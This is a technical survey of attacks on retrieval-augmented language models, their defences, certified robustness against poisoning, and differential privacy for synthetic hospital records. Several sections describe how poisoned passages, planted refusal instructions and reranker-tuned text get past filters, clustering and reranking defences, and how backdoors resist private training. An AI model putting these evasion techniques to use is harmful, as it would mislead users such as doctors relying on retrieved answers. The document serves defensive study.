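| AstuteRAG: model combines passages with its own knowledge | 58% | 42% | 69% | 1% |
| RobustRAG: model reads each passage separately | 31% | 28% | 26% | 11% |
| TrustRAG: clustering, then the model's own knowledge | 5% | 3% | 4% | 1% |

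InstructRAG and AstuteRAG almost eliminated forced refusals, because a model that can answer the question without retrieval can easily recover from a planted instruction to refuse. Plausible false claims are harder for it to reject. RobustRAG has a mathematical guarantee, explained in the next section, that holds only if poisoned passages make up a small enough share of those retrieved.

### Filters for odd or repeated text

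The two simple filters failed because PoisonedRAG's passages consist of an ordinary question and fluent model-written prose. Genuine collections also contain text from many sources and in many styles, so no single threshold separates normal text from suspicious text. Yang and colleagues likewise found that their own poisoned passages had a higher average perplexity than genuine ones on Natural Questions (55 compared with 32), but the two groups overlapped so much that any cut-off would either miss many poisoned passages or discard many genuine ones.

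Removing exact duplicates doesn't help either, since an attacker can use a language model to word each planted passage differently. In Zou and colleagues' test, this filter did not change the attack's success rate.

A simple check for copied questions does much better against older attacks. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dropped any fetched passage containing text that nearly matched the user's question. This kept the success rates of PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and planted instructions below 12% on every model and question set they tried, with little effect on accuracy. The check wouldn't suit every collection, though. Many hospitals publish advice as lists of frequently asked questions, and the check could remove those pages when someone asks one of the questions. It would also remove the correct passages that protected Zhang and colleagues' enriched collections, because those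 passages also begin with the question.

Jung and colleagues designed their own attack, CamoDocs, to get around such checks. Its passages mix the false claim with ordinary, relevant text and don't copy the question. They also differ enough from one another that they don't form an obvious group. The researchers planted ten of them for each HotpotQA question and tested seven defences. Averaged over the defences, the attack succeeded 61.8% of the time on GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% on Claude Haiku 4.5. When the researchers added the question to the passages, the attack got past several other defences more often, but the question check easily detected it. An attacker therefore has to give up some ranking advantage to avoid detection.

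Xu and colleagues describe FilterRAG as a filter that learns subtler statistical differences between poisoned and genuine passages. It is not among the seven defences in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark or the seven in Jung and colleagues' main comparison, so its results can't be compared directly with the others here. Any filter of this kind depends on poisoned text continuing to differ from genuine text in the ways it has learned, and CamoDocs shows that an attacker can deliberately reduce such differences.

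### Rerankers

Many commercial systems re-sort the retriever's candidates with a second model, called a reranker. It processes each candidate together with the user's question, so it can detect that a question pasted in front of a paragraph doesn't fit the text that follows, which comparing embeddings would miss.

Yang and colleagues trained a reranker on 1,000 ordinary examples and no poisoned ones. They also attached the user's question to every candidate passage, so a passage that already contained the question gained no advantage. With Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, this defence reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 72.6% to 34.8%, and that of CorruptRAG's simpler version from 85.8% to 3.0%. Unlike most defences, it also improved accuracy when there was no attack, from 33.4% to 37.4%.

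The same researchers ran the strongest test. They wrote poisoned passages in a style that rerankers tend to favour, then made small spelling changes that raised the score further. With five such passages per question, the attack succeeded 72.2% of the time on the same system. Choosing the spelling changes requires a copy of the reranker, but the attack still succeeded 63.0% of the time without them. Passages tuned on one reranker also worked on another, with the success rate on HotpotQA falling only from 72.8% to 65.8% when the target system used a different reranker from the attacker's.

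Jung and colleagues found reranking less effective against attacks that copy the question, since the copied question makes a passage look more relevant. Yang and colleagues also attached the question to every candidate passage, which may explain the difference. A developer who adds an off-the-shelf reranker without this step may not get the same protection.

### Clustering and its cost

Passages that an attacker writes for one question tend to resemble one another, and TrustRAG uses this similarity to detect them. It clusters the fetched passages by their embeddings and removes clusters that are suspiciously tight. The model then answers from the remaining passages and what it learned in training. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, no attack on TrustRAG succeeded more than 6% of the time.

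But genuine passages about the same subject resemble one another too. Zhang and colleagues examined TrustRAG's logs and found that it often removed every fetched passage, even when all were genuine. In a collection built from the SQuAD dataset, with 30 correct passages added per question, it discarded 84% to 100% of the genuine passages fetched. In most settings, accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower than in an undefended system that was not under attack.

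Even that understates the loss of accuracy for a system whose documents contain information the model doesn't have. The usual test questions come from Wikipedia and web searches, so a model can often answer them from memory after TrustRAG has removed the relevant passages. Jung and colleagues therefore tried NeoQA, a question set about fictional events that no model could have learned about in training. With no attack, TrustRAG removed 91.5% of the fetched passages, and accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%. A model wouldn't have learned the contents of patient letters in training either, so the hospital would lose most of the benefit of making them searchable.

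TrustRAG also slows answering and is less effective against newer attacks. In Yang and colleagues' tests, answering a question took about 2 seconds without TrustRAG, 10 seconds with it and 15 seconds with RobustRAG. Adding TrustRAG to the system with a reranker reduced the success rate of their strongest attack from 72.2% to 48.0%.

### Checking passages against each other

Other defences look for passages that the rest of the evidence doesn't support. GRADA, which Xu and colleagues include in their survey, treats the fetched passages as a graph and uses the connections between them to find the weakly supported ones. If four pages of guidance recommend five weeks of blood thinners and one recommends one week, GRADA should identify the one-week page as weakly supported.

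Checks like this need enough genuine passages to compare against. In PoisonedRAG's original test, an average of 4.8 of the five fetched passages were poisoned, so the passage that differed from the rest would usually have been the genuine one. Jung and colleagues report that RobustRAG failed in their tests because poisoned passages often made up half or more of those fetched. Neither their main comparison nor Zhang and colleagues' benchmark includes GRADA, so it remains unclear how well GRADA works when most of the fetched passages are poisoned.

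According to Xu and colleagues, RAGShield makes a narrower comparison, checking numerical claims across sources and over time. This could catch a page whose recommended duration suddenly changes from five weeks to one, but not a false claim that contains no number. It is one of the few defences that researchers have tested against attackers who know how it works.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

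Once someone notices a wrong answer, tracing its cause is much easier in retrieval than in training. The passages responsible are among the few that the system fetched, whereas thousands of training documents may have contributed to a behaviour. RAG-Forensics searches for the passages that caused a malicious answer. *Who Taught the Lie?*, also covered in Xu and colleagues' survey, describes a method that scores each passage's responsibility using evidence from both the search and the answer.

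The obvious approach is to remove one passage at a time and ask the question again. With five passages, this takes five extra runs. It works when only one passage is poisoned, but if three make the same false claim, removing any one of them may not change the answer. The investigator would then have to test combinations. Five passages allow

2⁵ − 1 = 31

non-empty combinations, which is manageable for one incident but far too slow for every answer. With 50 passages, there are over 10¹⁵ combinations, so a practical method has to rank the suspects first.

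Zou and colleagues doubt that checking passages after an error is practical, because systems also give wrong answers for many reasons other than poisoning, and staff would spend most of their time on those. Such checks also depend on someone recognising that an answer is wrong. A hospital that wants to be able to make them should at least log the passages the system fetched for each answer, since later edits to the collection could otherwise make an old answer impossible to reproduce. If the hospital finds a poisoned passage, it can look for others from the same source.

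### Signed sources

A signature lets a system check where a document came from. The publisher computes a hash of the document and signs it with a secret key. Before indexing the document, the hospital recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. If anyone else has written or altered the text, the check fails. Xu and colleagues describe two systems built on provenance. D-RAG spreads provenance records and access control across several parties, and Proof-Carrying Answers extends the cryptographic record from the source documents to the finished answer.

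This kind of check doesn't depend on how the poisoned text is written, so an outsider would gain nothing from CamoDocs' careful wording. But like the integrity checks described earlier, it can't catch a falsehood from someone with a valid account. It also reduces coverage, because most web pages carry no signature and a hospital that applied the check strictly would have to leave them out.

Researchers have paid little attention to protecting the document collection. Of the 64 attack papers in Xu and colleagues' survey, 42 describe attacks that begin by altering the documents, but only four of the 56 defence papers cover defences at that stage, two by recording provenance and two by tracing. Most of the other defences act only after the system has retrieved the poisoned documents.

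### How realistic the simulations are

Most of these experiments assume that the attacker knows the target question in advance, but the attacker doesn't need its exact wording. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword each question, the passages written for the original wording still succeeded 79% to 93% of the time with PaLM 2. An attacker who wants to mislead doctors about blood thinners can guess roughly what they will ask. Some attackers want to influence every answer on a topic rather than the answer to a particular question. Xu and colleagues found broad aims of this sort, including the extraction of unknown documents, in 31 of the 64 attack papers but only two of the 56 defence papers.

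The experiments also assume that the attacker can add passages to the collection. As the earlier examples of wikis, support tickets and public web pages showed, this is realistic for some collections but not others. An outsider would find it hard to add a discharge letter to the hospital's records but might well be able to publish a page that its software collects as medical guidance. The success rates apply only once the poison is in the collection, so the overall risk also depends on how likely an attacker is to get it there.

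Short factual answers make an attack's success easy to score, but they may also make attacks more likely to succeed. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the instructions told the model to "provide only the final answer, with no explanations or extra context", so a model that retrieved three passages giving one week and two giving five weeks had to pick one. An assistant that gives its sources could point out the disagreement and leave the decision to the doctor. InstructRAG, which makes the model explain its answer, only cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62% to 57%, so explanation alone does little to protect the model, though it might alert the reader. These figures don't measure how often a doctor would act on the wrong answer.

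Later models have also proved vulnerable since the original PoisonedRAG tests, whose default model, PaLM 2, is no longer available. When GPT-4.1 generated the poisoned text, the attack succeeded 84% of the time on both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted markedly better than the other models in the benchmark, particularly when the attacker wanted a specific wrong answer, which suggests that developers can train or design models to accept retrieved text less readily. The most recent results, from Jung and colleagues, are for GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both are small models, and the strongest models of late 2026 may resist better. Yang and colleagues' main experiments and all of Lu and colleagues' experiments used open models with at most 9 billion parameters.

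Researchers ran all of these attacks on private copies of document collections, so the success rates have not been confirmed on live search. A search company may refuse to index a suspicious page or rank it below established sites, but an attacker can also watch the results and revise the page until it works. The audits of Kremlin-aligned websites described earlier tested live chatbots, but the auditors did not control what the sites published and had no matching version of the web without that material for comparison. We therefore can't use the audits to determine whether a success rate of 60% or 90% would hold outside the laboratory.

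## Mathematical guarantees against poisoning and disclosure

Several defences that stopped early attacks on retrieval sources failed against newer attacks such as CamoDocs. A certificate avoids this problem because it is a mathematical guarantee that no attack, known or unknown, can change a result while the attacker stays within a stated limit, usually a number of poisoned records. Differential privacy offers a similar guarantee against disclosure, and its formula also limits poisoning.

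### Votes by separately trained models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split a training set into many parts, train a separate model on each, and have the models vote on every answer. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part according to that example's content alone. Adding or removing one example therefore changes only one part, and so at most one vote. Each changed vote can take one from the leading answer and give it to the runner-up. If these have n₁ and n₂ votes, the leader is safe from r added or removed examples when

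n₁ − n₂ > 2r

Altering an example counts as two changes, because the new version may belong in a different part.

The proof holds even if a single bad example gives the attacker full control of the model trained on that part. It also requires that training on the same part always produces the same model, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix the random numbers.

The price is accuracy, since each model learns from a small share of the data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on three collections of small images. The last column shows how many added or removed images the system could withstand while still guaranteeing a correct answer for half of the test images:

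| Images | Parts | Accuracy | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 photos of objects and animals | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 photos of objects and animals | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

With 250 parts, the individual photo models were right only 35% of the time, and the guarantee shrank even though there were more votes. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that some such trade-off is unavoidable. If a task takes about n clean examples to learn, a training set of N examples can withstand only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. If the conjecture is right and the models learn as efficiently as possible, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

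*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on models trained on unpoisoned data.

### Guarantees for generated text

Voting is harder to apply to text, because each token depends on the ones before it and there are too many possible replies to list. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, have the models vote on each token or short phrase. They tested this on an agent that chooses among 150 software tools. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each part.

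In the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the training data, to make the agent produce a different valid tool call. The hospital's collection of letters is the same size as this training data, so 249 is about the number of poisoned letters in the earlier detection example. The agent chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. A certificate protects wrong answers from change as well as right ones, so it does not help with the other 33%. Running all 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel on enough processors would remove the delay but not the hardware cost.

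Guarantees for longer text are much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker also trained chat models on 20 parts of a human-preference dataset. With one poisoned example, their best method could guarantee that about the first eight tokens of a reply would not change, and with nine poisoned examples, only about one token. A discharge letter runs to hundreds of tokens. It is easier to guarantee that an attacker can't produce one particular harmful text. Even when the start of such a text was in place, the basic method could rule out its continuation for 20 to 25 tokens with one poisoned example and 8 or 9 with nine.

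Voting can help even when no one can prove that it will. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than any certificate covered, the attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model and less than 6% of the time against the vote. This result is experimental, and a different attack might succeed more often.

All 500 tool-choosing models started from the same pretrained model. If that model already contained a backdoor, the attacker could win all 500 votes without changing the fine-tuning data.

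### Votes by retrieved passages

RobustRAG, one of the defences compared in the previous section, applies the same idea to retrieval. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) have the model answer from each passage separately and then combine the answers.

Suppose the hospital's system fetches ten passages about blood thinners. Seven support five weeks of treatment, one supports one week, and two support neither. If an attacker changes two of the seven to say one week, five weeks still wins by 5 votes to 3. Changing three makes it a 4–4 tie, so the guarantee covers two changed passages but not three.

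Planted passages work slightly differently because they push out the lowest-ranked genuine ones. Three planted passages would lose 7 to 3 if they replaced the three that did not support five weeks. If they replaced three that did, the result would again be a tie.

Simple counting works for multiple-choice questions but not for free text, where "five weeks" and "35 days" would count as different answers. One version of RobustRAG therefore collects keywords from the separate answers, keeps those that appear often enough, and has the model write a final answer from these keywords alone. In the short-answer tests, if all ten passages produced an answer, a keyword had to appear in at least two of the answers. One planted passage could not introduce a new keyword by itself, but it could provide the second appearance for a word that only one genuine passage supported. To certify a question, Xiang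 and colleagues ran the model on every set of keywords that the attacker could produce and required every resulting answer to be correct. Another version adds up the probabilities that the model gives each possible next token after reading each passage, so a single passage can add at most 1 to any token's total.

The results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, using ten passages per question, show the cost in accuracy and the size of the guarantee. Ranges cover the two versions:

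| Questions | No defence, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | Guaranteed with one planted passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| News, short answer | 61% | 61–64% | 31–34% |
| Natural Questions | 57% | 53–56% | 31–36% |

The largest loss on any question set was seven percentage points, with a different model. Losses were larger on longer text. RobustRAG lost 1 to 15 points on short biographies, which another model scored from 0 to 100. It took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an undefended system, although Yang and colleagues later measured a larger slowdown.

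Guaranteed accuracy is a minimum. Under two real attacks, Llama 2 with RobustRAG answered 59% to 64% of the short-answer news questions correctly, about twice the guaranteed share. But the guarantee can be computed only on a test set, because it requires clean passages and the correct answer, so the hospital could not attach it to a live answer. A vote among trained models can provide a guarantee for a live answer, because the margin shows how many training examples an attacker would have had to add or remove to change that answer.

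The guarantee falls to zero when five of the ten passages are poisoned. In the original PoisonedRAG test, nearly all the fetched passages were poisoned, so no guarantee of this kind could have applied. Xiang and colleagues argue that small numbers of poisoned passages are realistic in web search because an attacker would struggle to take over most of the top results. That argument doesn't apply to a hospital wiki that any employee can edit. Voting also needs several genuine sources for the same fact, but the medication Mrs Jones went home with may appear in only one letter.

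### The definition of differential privacy

A vote limits how far a few records can change an answer. Differential privacy (DP) limits how far one record can change the probability of any output. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, give the standard definition. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set S of possible outputs,

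Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

For the hospital, M could be the whole process of training a generator on real letters and producing synthetic ones, and S could be the set of all outputs that mention a certain rare diagnosis. Suppose the probability of such an output is 1% if Mrs Jones's letter is left out. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, including her letter can raise this probability to at most 2.7%. The rule works in both directions, so including the letter also can't lower the probability below 0.37%.

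The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller value means stronger protection. Ponomareva and colleagues describe values below 10 as reasonable and values below 1 as strong. The number δ allows for a small chance that the ε limit fails. Developers usually set δ below one divided by the number of records. For 50,000 letters, one common formula gives a δ of about 1 in 148,000.

Procedures meet the definition by adding randomness. Suppose a clinic asks patients whether they have ever had treatment for addiction, and each patient tells the truth with probability 3/4 and otherwise gives the opposite answer. Patients who have had treatment are three times as likely to say yes as those who have not. Since 3 ≈ e^1.1, the survey has ε ≈ 1.1 and δ = 0. No single answer reveals much, but the clinic can still estimate the total. If the true share is p, the expected share of yes answers is 1/4 + p/2,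 so 30% yes answers would suggest that about 10% of patients have had treatment. Language models need a more complicated procedure, which limits each example's influence during training and adds random noise.

Two guarantees of ε = 1 can differ in strength depending on what "differ by one record" means. Some definitions compare datasets where one has an extra record, while others compare datasets where one record replaces another, which amounts to a removal and an addition. Ponomareva and colleagues consider a guarantee for replacement about twice as strong at the same ε.

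### Using the data more than once

Privacy costs add up when several procedures use the same records. This property is called composition. If one output can change a probability by a factor of e^ε₁ and another by e^ε₂, then together they can change it by

e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂)

If a hospital trains a new generator on the same letters every year, with ε = 1 each time, the total ε after five years is at most 5. This limit comes from adding the yearly values, and more careful accounting can often give a lower one.

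A finished private generator can produce more text without weakening its privacy guarantee. This follows from post-processing, the rule that no calculation on a private output can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the private records again. Suppose a program f turns the generator into a collection of letters. The collection falls in some set S exactly when the generator is one of those that f maps into S. The definition already limits the probability of getting such a generator, so it also limits the probability of getting such a collection. The hospital can therefore produce 50,000 letters or 5 million, correct their spelling, and train any number of models on them.

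The rule stops applying if staff use the original letters again. For example, if they compare the synthetic letters with the real ones and keep the closest matches, that selection is a new use of the private data and needs its own share of the privacy budget.

### What counts as one record

The unit of privacy is whatever the guarantee protects as a single item. If the hospital protects each letter with ε = 1, a patient with one letter gets the full protection, but a patient with 40 letters is guaranteed only ε = 40. Removing those letters one at a time takes 40 steps, and each step can change a probability by a factor of up to e. Together, the steps can change it by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁷, so the guarantee gives that patient no practical protection.

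With δ above zero, the guarantee collapses even sooner. Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, give the general rule for k records:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

With ε = 1 and δ = 1/148,000, the last term exceeds 1 once a patient has 13 letters. The limit then rules nothing out, because no probability can be greater than 1. The patient's real exposure may be much smaller than this conversion suggests, but the hospital could not prove that from the letter-level guarantee.

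The better solution is to treat each patient as one unit. The hospital groups each patient's letters, usually caps how many it uses, and calculates the noise needed to hide the whole group. This leaves fewer units to learn from. Fine-tuning a language model with DP typically needs at least tens of thousands of units, according to Ponomareva and colleagues. If the 50,000 letters came from 10,000 patients, the hospital would be near that minimum. Some data-sharing projects might want to protect each hospital as one unit, but few could find enough hospitals.

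### A limit on membership inference

The definition leads directly to a limit on how well anyone can tell whether a record was in the dataset. Let S be all the outputs that would make an attacker guess that Mrs Jones's letter was included. The detection rate (TPR) is the probability of such an output when her letter is in the data, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the same probability when it isn't. With δ = 0, the definition gives TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR. Applying it to the outputs outside S gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR). Together these mean that

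TPR ≤ min[e^ε × FPR, 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − FPR)]

For an attacker who accepts a 1% false-positive rate, the limits are:

| ε | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 54.6% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

At ε = 8, which is still reasonable by the usual standard, the proof alone rules out almost nothing. Even ε = 1 leaves some risk. If half the people an attacker tests are in the dataset and the attack reaches the 2.7% limit, 73% of the people it flags are in the dataset.

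Measured leakage is often far below these limits, partly because the proof allows for an attacker who may know every other record in the dataset and have enormous computing power. A real attacker may see only the synthetic letters. The limit must also hold for the most exposed record possible, and an ordinary discharge letter usually affects the output less. The mathematics may overstate the loss too. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) used poisoned records to measure leakage and investigate whether private training protects data better than its proof guarantees. But a low measurement from any audit by attack can't replace the proven limit.

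*Truth Serum* (2022) shows that an attacker who poisons a training set can make the model leak more about other people's records. Differential privacy still protects those people, because its guarantee holds for any dataset, including a poisoned one.

### The same formula as a limit on poisoning

When δ = 0, if one record can change the probability of an outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, then k poisoned records can multiply it by at most e^(kε). The outcome could be that the trained model has a working backdoor.

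For 250 poisoned letters and ε = 1, the factor is e^250, a number with 109 digits, so the guarantee sets no useful limit. Even five poisoned letters allow a factor of 148. With ε = 0.01, 250 letters allow a factor of e^2.5, or about 12, so the chance of an outcome could rise from 1% to about 12%. But ε = 0.01 is a hundred times stricter than the usual standard for strong privacy and would normally require so much noise that the model would learn little. At ordinary values of ε, DP can't match the tool-calling certificate, which covered about 250 poisoned examples.

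Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, first proved this kind of limit. They give the attacker a cost that measures how far the trained model is from the attacker's goal. To cut the expected cost by a factor of τ, the attacker must change at least

k ≥ (1/ε) × ln τ

records. Cutting it to a tenth takes at least 24 records at ε = 0.1, but only three at ε = 1. With δ above zero, the proof is weaker and no longer rules out a finite number of records reducing the cost to zero.

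Ma and colleagues also built attacks on simple private models. The attacks worked once the attacker could change enough records, but they did less damage than the proven limit allows. Either stronger attacks are possible or the limit is loose.

Oprea and Jagielski argue that DP is not itself a defence. They point out that Ma and colleagues compared poisoned private models with clean private models, but a developer deciding whether to use DP needs a comparison with ordinary training. In their own test, they trained simple models to tell handwritten 3s from 5s and replaced five training examples with mislabelled copies of one target image. They measured how far the error on that image rose above its level in a clean, ordinary model. At ε = 1, the rise was typically more than 16 times as large in the private models as in the ordinary ones, and at ε = 0.5 it was 27 times as large.

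This is consistent with the proof, which only limits how much poison can change a private model relative to a private model trained on clean data, which may already be poor. The private models made more errors partly because of the noise added for privacy, and the measure includes those errors along with the ones the poison caused. Oprea and Jagielski's comparison is more useful for a hospital that mainly wants accurate answers.

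They suggest that private training sometimes resists poisoning because it clips, or caps, each example's influence on an update. At three of the four settings, models trained with clipping but no added noise resisted the attack better than ordinary models in 45% to 60% of cases, so clipping is at best a partial explanation.

*Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (Razmi, Lou and Xiong, 2023) tested image models against a backdoor that worked 98% of the time on an undefended model trained on photos. Adding more noise lowered both the attack's success and the model's accuracy. Other settings, such as the choice of training algorithm, also had a large effect. The attack altered half the images in one category, which would be about 2,500 photos in the full collection. At any usual ε, the proven limit for that many records is too loose to guarantee anything, so it can't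 explain why the defence worked.

Razmi and colleagues tested private methods including PATE, which trains separate models on separate parts of the data and adds noise to their votes. They attribute much of PATE's resistance to poisoning to the separate models, which are also the basis of Deep Partition Aggregation.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) tightens the DP limits by tracking the whole trade-off between ε and δ instead of a single pair of values. It also combines randomness in training with randomness added to the model's input, so one certificate covers a backdoor attacker, who changes both the training data and the input. The experiments used only the handwritten digits and the photos of objects and animals from Levine and Feizi's tests, and nobody has yet shown that the method gives useful guarantees for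 large language models.

### Outside the proofs

DP hides what is particular to one record and preserves what many records share, whether or not it is true. If an old template put the wrong dose in 3,000 of the hospital's letters, a good private generator should learn that error along with the correct medical facts. Voting would not remove the error either, because 3,000 letters spread over 500 parts would reach almost every model.

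Secrets can also appear in several people's records. If a care home's door code is in the letters of 60 residents, a guarantee of ε = 1 per resident becomes ε = 60 for the code. A daughter's letter may describe her mother's hereditary disease, but the hospital's software files it under the daughter. Ponomareva and colleagues note that protecting every person would require labels for everyone connected to each document, which real datasets almost never have.

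A guarantee for fine-tuning covers only the fine-tuning data. Suppose a newspaper once reported Mrs Jones's operation and the article was in the generator's pretraining data. The generator could repeat the story without breaking the guarantee, because it could have done so even if her letter had not been in the fine-tuning data.

Finally, the program may not follow the procedure that the proof describes. A coding error might leave out some of the noise, or a developer might try 20 settings on the private letters and count only the last one towards the budget. The reported ε would then be too small. An audit can expose some of these mistakes. If an attack reliably detects planted canaries more often than the stated ε and δ allow, either the program or the proof is wrong.

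## Methods for generating synthetic records

Synthetic letters must draw on something in the hospital's real letters to resemble them. Methods with a DP guarantee add randomness when they use the real letters. The three main families that Ponomareva and colleagues compare add it during a training step, when choosing a token, or when selecting finished texts. Where a method adds randomness affects who sees the real letters, how many of them the hospital needs and how much computing it has to pay for.

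### Training a generator with noise

Most work on DP text follows a recipe that Yue, Inan and colleagues (2022) set out in *Synthetic Text Generation with Differential Privacy*. They fine-tune an existing language model on the private records with a modified training step:

1. The program takes a batch of records and computes a separate gradient for each one.
2. It clips the gradients, shortening any that is longer than a limit C to exactly that length.
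3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to the sum.
4. It uses the noisy sum to adjust the model's parameters, then moves on to another batch.

If gᵢ is the gradient of record i, the noisy sum is

Σ gᵢ × min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖) + noise

and the noise has a standard deviation of σC in every direction.

Removing Mrs Jones's letter changes the sum by at most C, however unusual the letter is. With C = 1 and σ = 1, 500 letters in a batch that push the parameters the same way at full strength contribute 500 to the sum, and noise of about 1 barely changes the total. A detail found only in her letter contributes at most 1, which the noise can hide. The model therefore learns the standard format of a discharge letter far more easily than it learns her medical history. Generating letters after training uses no more of the privacy budget.

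Yue and colleagues put a label such as "Business Type: Bar | Review Stars: 5.0" in front of each of 1.9 million business reviews, then used the same labels as prompts to generate synthetic reviews. They gave each label the same share of the synthetic reviews as it had in the real data, without adding noise, and they acknowledge that these shares can be private too. If only one of the hospital's letters had the label "addiction clinic", the exact count would reveal that such a patient existed. Adding noise to the counts would use little of the privacy budget.

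The real letters can stay on the hospital's own machines. But the hospital needs a model whose parameters it can change in this way, which rules out most commercial models.

The way the program divides text into training examples determines what the guarantee protects, because the program clips each example's gradient separately. If it splits each letter into passages, the unit of privacy is a passage, and the guarantee for a whole letter is weaker. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that packing, a common way to speed up training by combining several short texts into one example, can also change the unit of privacy.

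Computing a gradient for every record is slow and takes a lot of memory. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that fine-tuning GPT-2 Large, an old and fairly small model, on the same kind of reviews took 1,764 hours on a graphics processor. Generating 100,000 synthetic reviews afterwards took seven hours.

### Drawing each token from many prompts

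Private prediction adds the randomness during generation and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The program puts each letter from a group of real letters in its own prompt, with a request for a similar letter. For each prompt, the model scores every possible next token. The program combines the scores across the prompts, draws one token at random with better odds for higher scores, and adds it to every prompt. It repeats this until the synthetic letter is finished.

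The program has to clip the scores, or a single letter could decide which token comes next. Earlier methods clipped the whole score, which wasted privacy budget because most of a score reflects grammar and general knowledge that the model would have without the letter. Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *INVISIBLEINK*, add one prompt that contains no private letter and clip only the difference from its scores:

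s̄ = s_public + (1/B) Σ clip(sᵢ − s_public)

Here B is the number of real letters in the group, sᵢ is a token's score in the prompt with letter i, and clipping limits each difference to between −C and C. One letter can therefore change the combined score by at most C/B. When Vinod and colleagues generated text from a collection of hospital records, C = 1 left more than 95% of the differences unchanged. Clipping whole scores required a C of about 8, so the group had to be about eight times as large for the same privacy.

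The privacy cost grows with every token. For a text of T tokens, it is approximately

ρ = (T/2) × (C / Bτ)², ε ≈ ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

where τ is the temperature, a setting that makes the draw more random as it rises. Suppose a synthetic discharge letter has 400 tokens, with C = 1, τ = 1 and δ = 1/148,000 as before. At ε = 10, the hospital needs 12 real letters for each synthetic one, and at ε = 1 it needs 100. If each real letter goes into only one group, the costs of different synthetic letters don't add up. The 50,000 real letters would then yield about 4,200 synthetic letters at ε = 10 but only 500 at ε = 1.

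Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that older methods produce about 25 texts of 200 tokens from 1,000 real records at ε = 10, compared with about 110 by the formula above.

The amount of computation also depends on the size of the group, since the model has to process every prompt in it for each new token. A group of 100 letters would take about 100 times as much computation as ordinary generation. Vinod and colleagues report generating long private text with less than ten times the computation of ordinary generation.

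In this method, the model reads real letters and the program needs the model's score for every possible token, so the hospital would probably run an open model itself. To protect each patient rather than each letter, it would have to put all of a patient's letters in the same prompt.

### Voting on texts from a public model

In private evolution, the model that generates the text never receives a real letter. A method for images came first, and Xie and colleagues adapted it to text under the name Aug-PE. It works in rounds:

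1. A public model generates candidate letters from a prompt that contains nothing private.
2. An embedding model turns the candidates and the real letters into embeddings. For each real letter, the program gives one vote to the nearest candidate.
3. The program adds random noise to every candidate's count, including counts of zero.
4. It keeps the candidates with the highest noisy counts and has the public model reword them or fill in blanked-out words. The winners and their new versions enter the next round.

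One real letter adds one vote to one count, so moderate noise is enough to hide it. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (Ma and Rajtmajer, 2026) lists noise with a standard deviation of 3.68 votes for Aug-PE at ε = 1 on a set of about 9,000 records, which is the amount one round requires. Ten rounds need √10 times as much noise, or about 12 votes, to keep the same total ε.

Suppose that in one round the hospital's letters give 120 votes to a candidate about a hip replacement, 35 to one about a kidney infection and 5 to one about a rare muscle disease. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* (2023), which introduced the image version, reduces the influence of noise by applying a threshold to the noisy counts. With noise of 12 votes and a threshold of 30, the results would be:

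| Candidate letter | Real votes | Noisy count, 95% of the time | Chance of passing the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip replacement | 120 | 96 to 144 | almost 100% |
| Kidney infection | 35 | 11 to 59 | 66% |
| Rare muscle disease | 5 | −19 to 29 | 2% |
| A letter unlike any real one | 0 | −24 to 24 | 0.6% |

The hip replacement letter passes the threshold in any realistic draw of the noise. The rare disease usually disappears, and if there are 1,000 candidates with no real votes, about six will pass by chance. Aug-PE keeps a fixed number of top candidates instead of using a threshold, but the noise has the same effect on common and rare letters as it does with a threshold. The noise that hides the five patients well also means that a model trained on the result would learn little about their disease.

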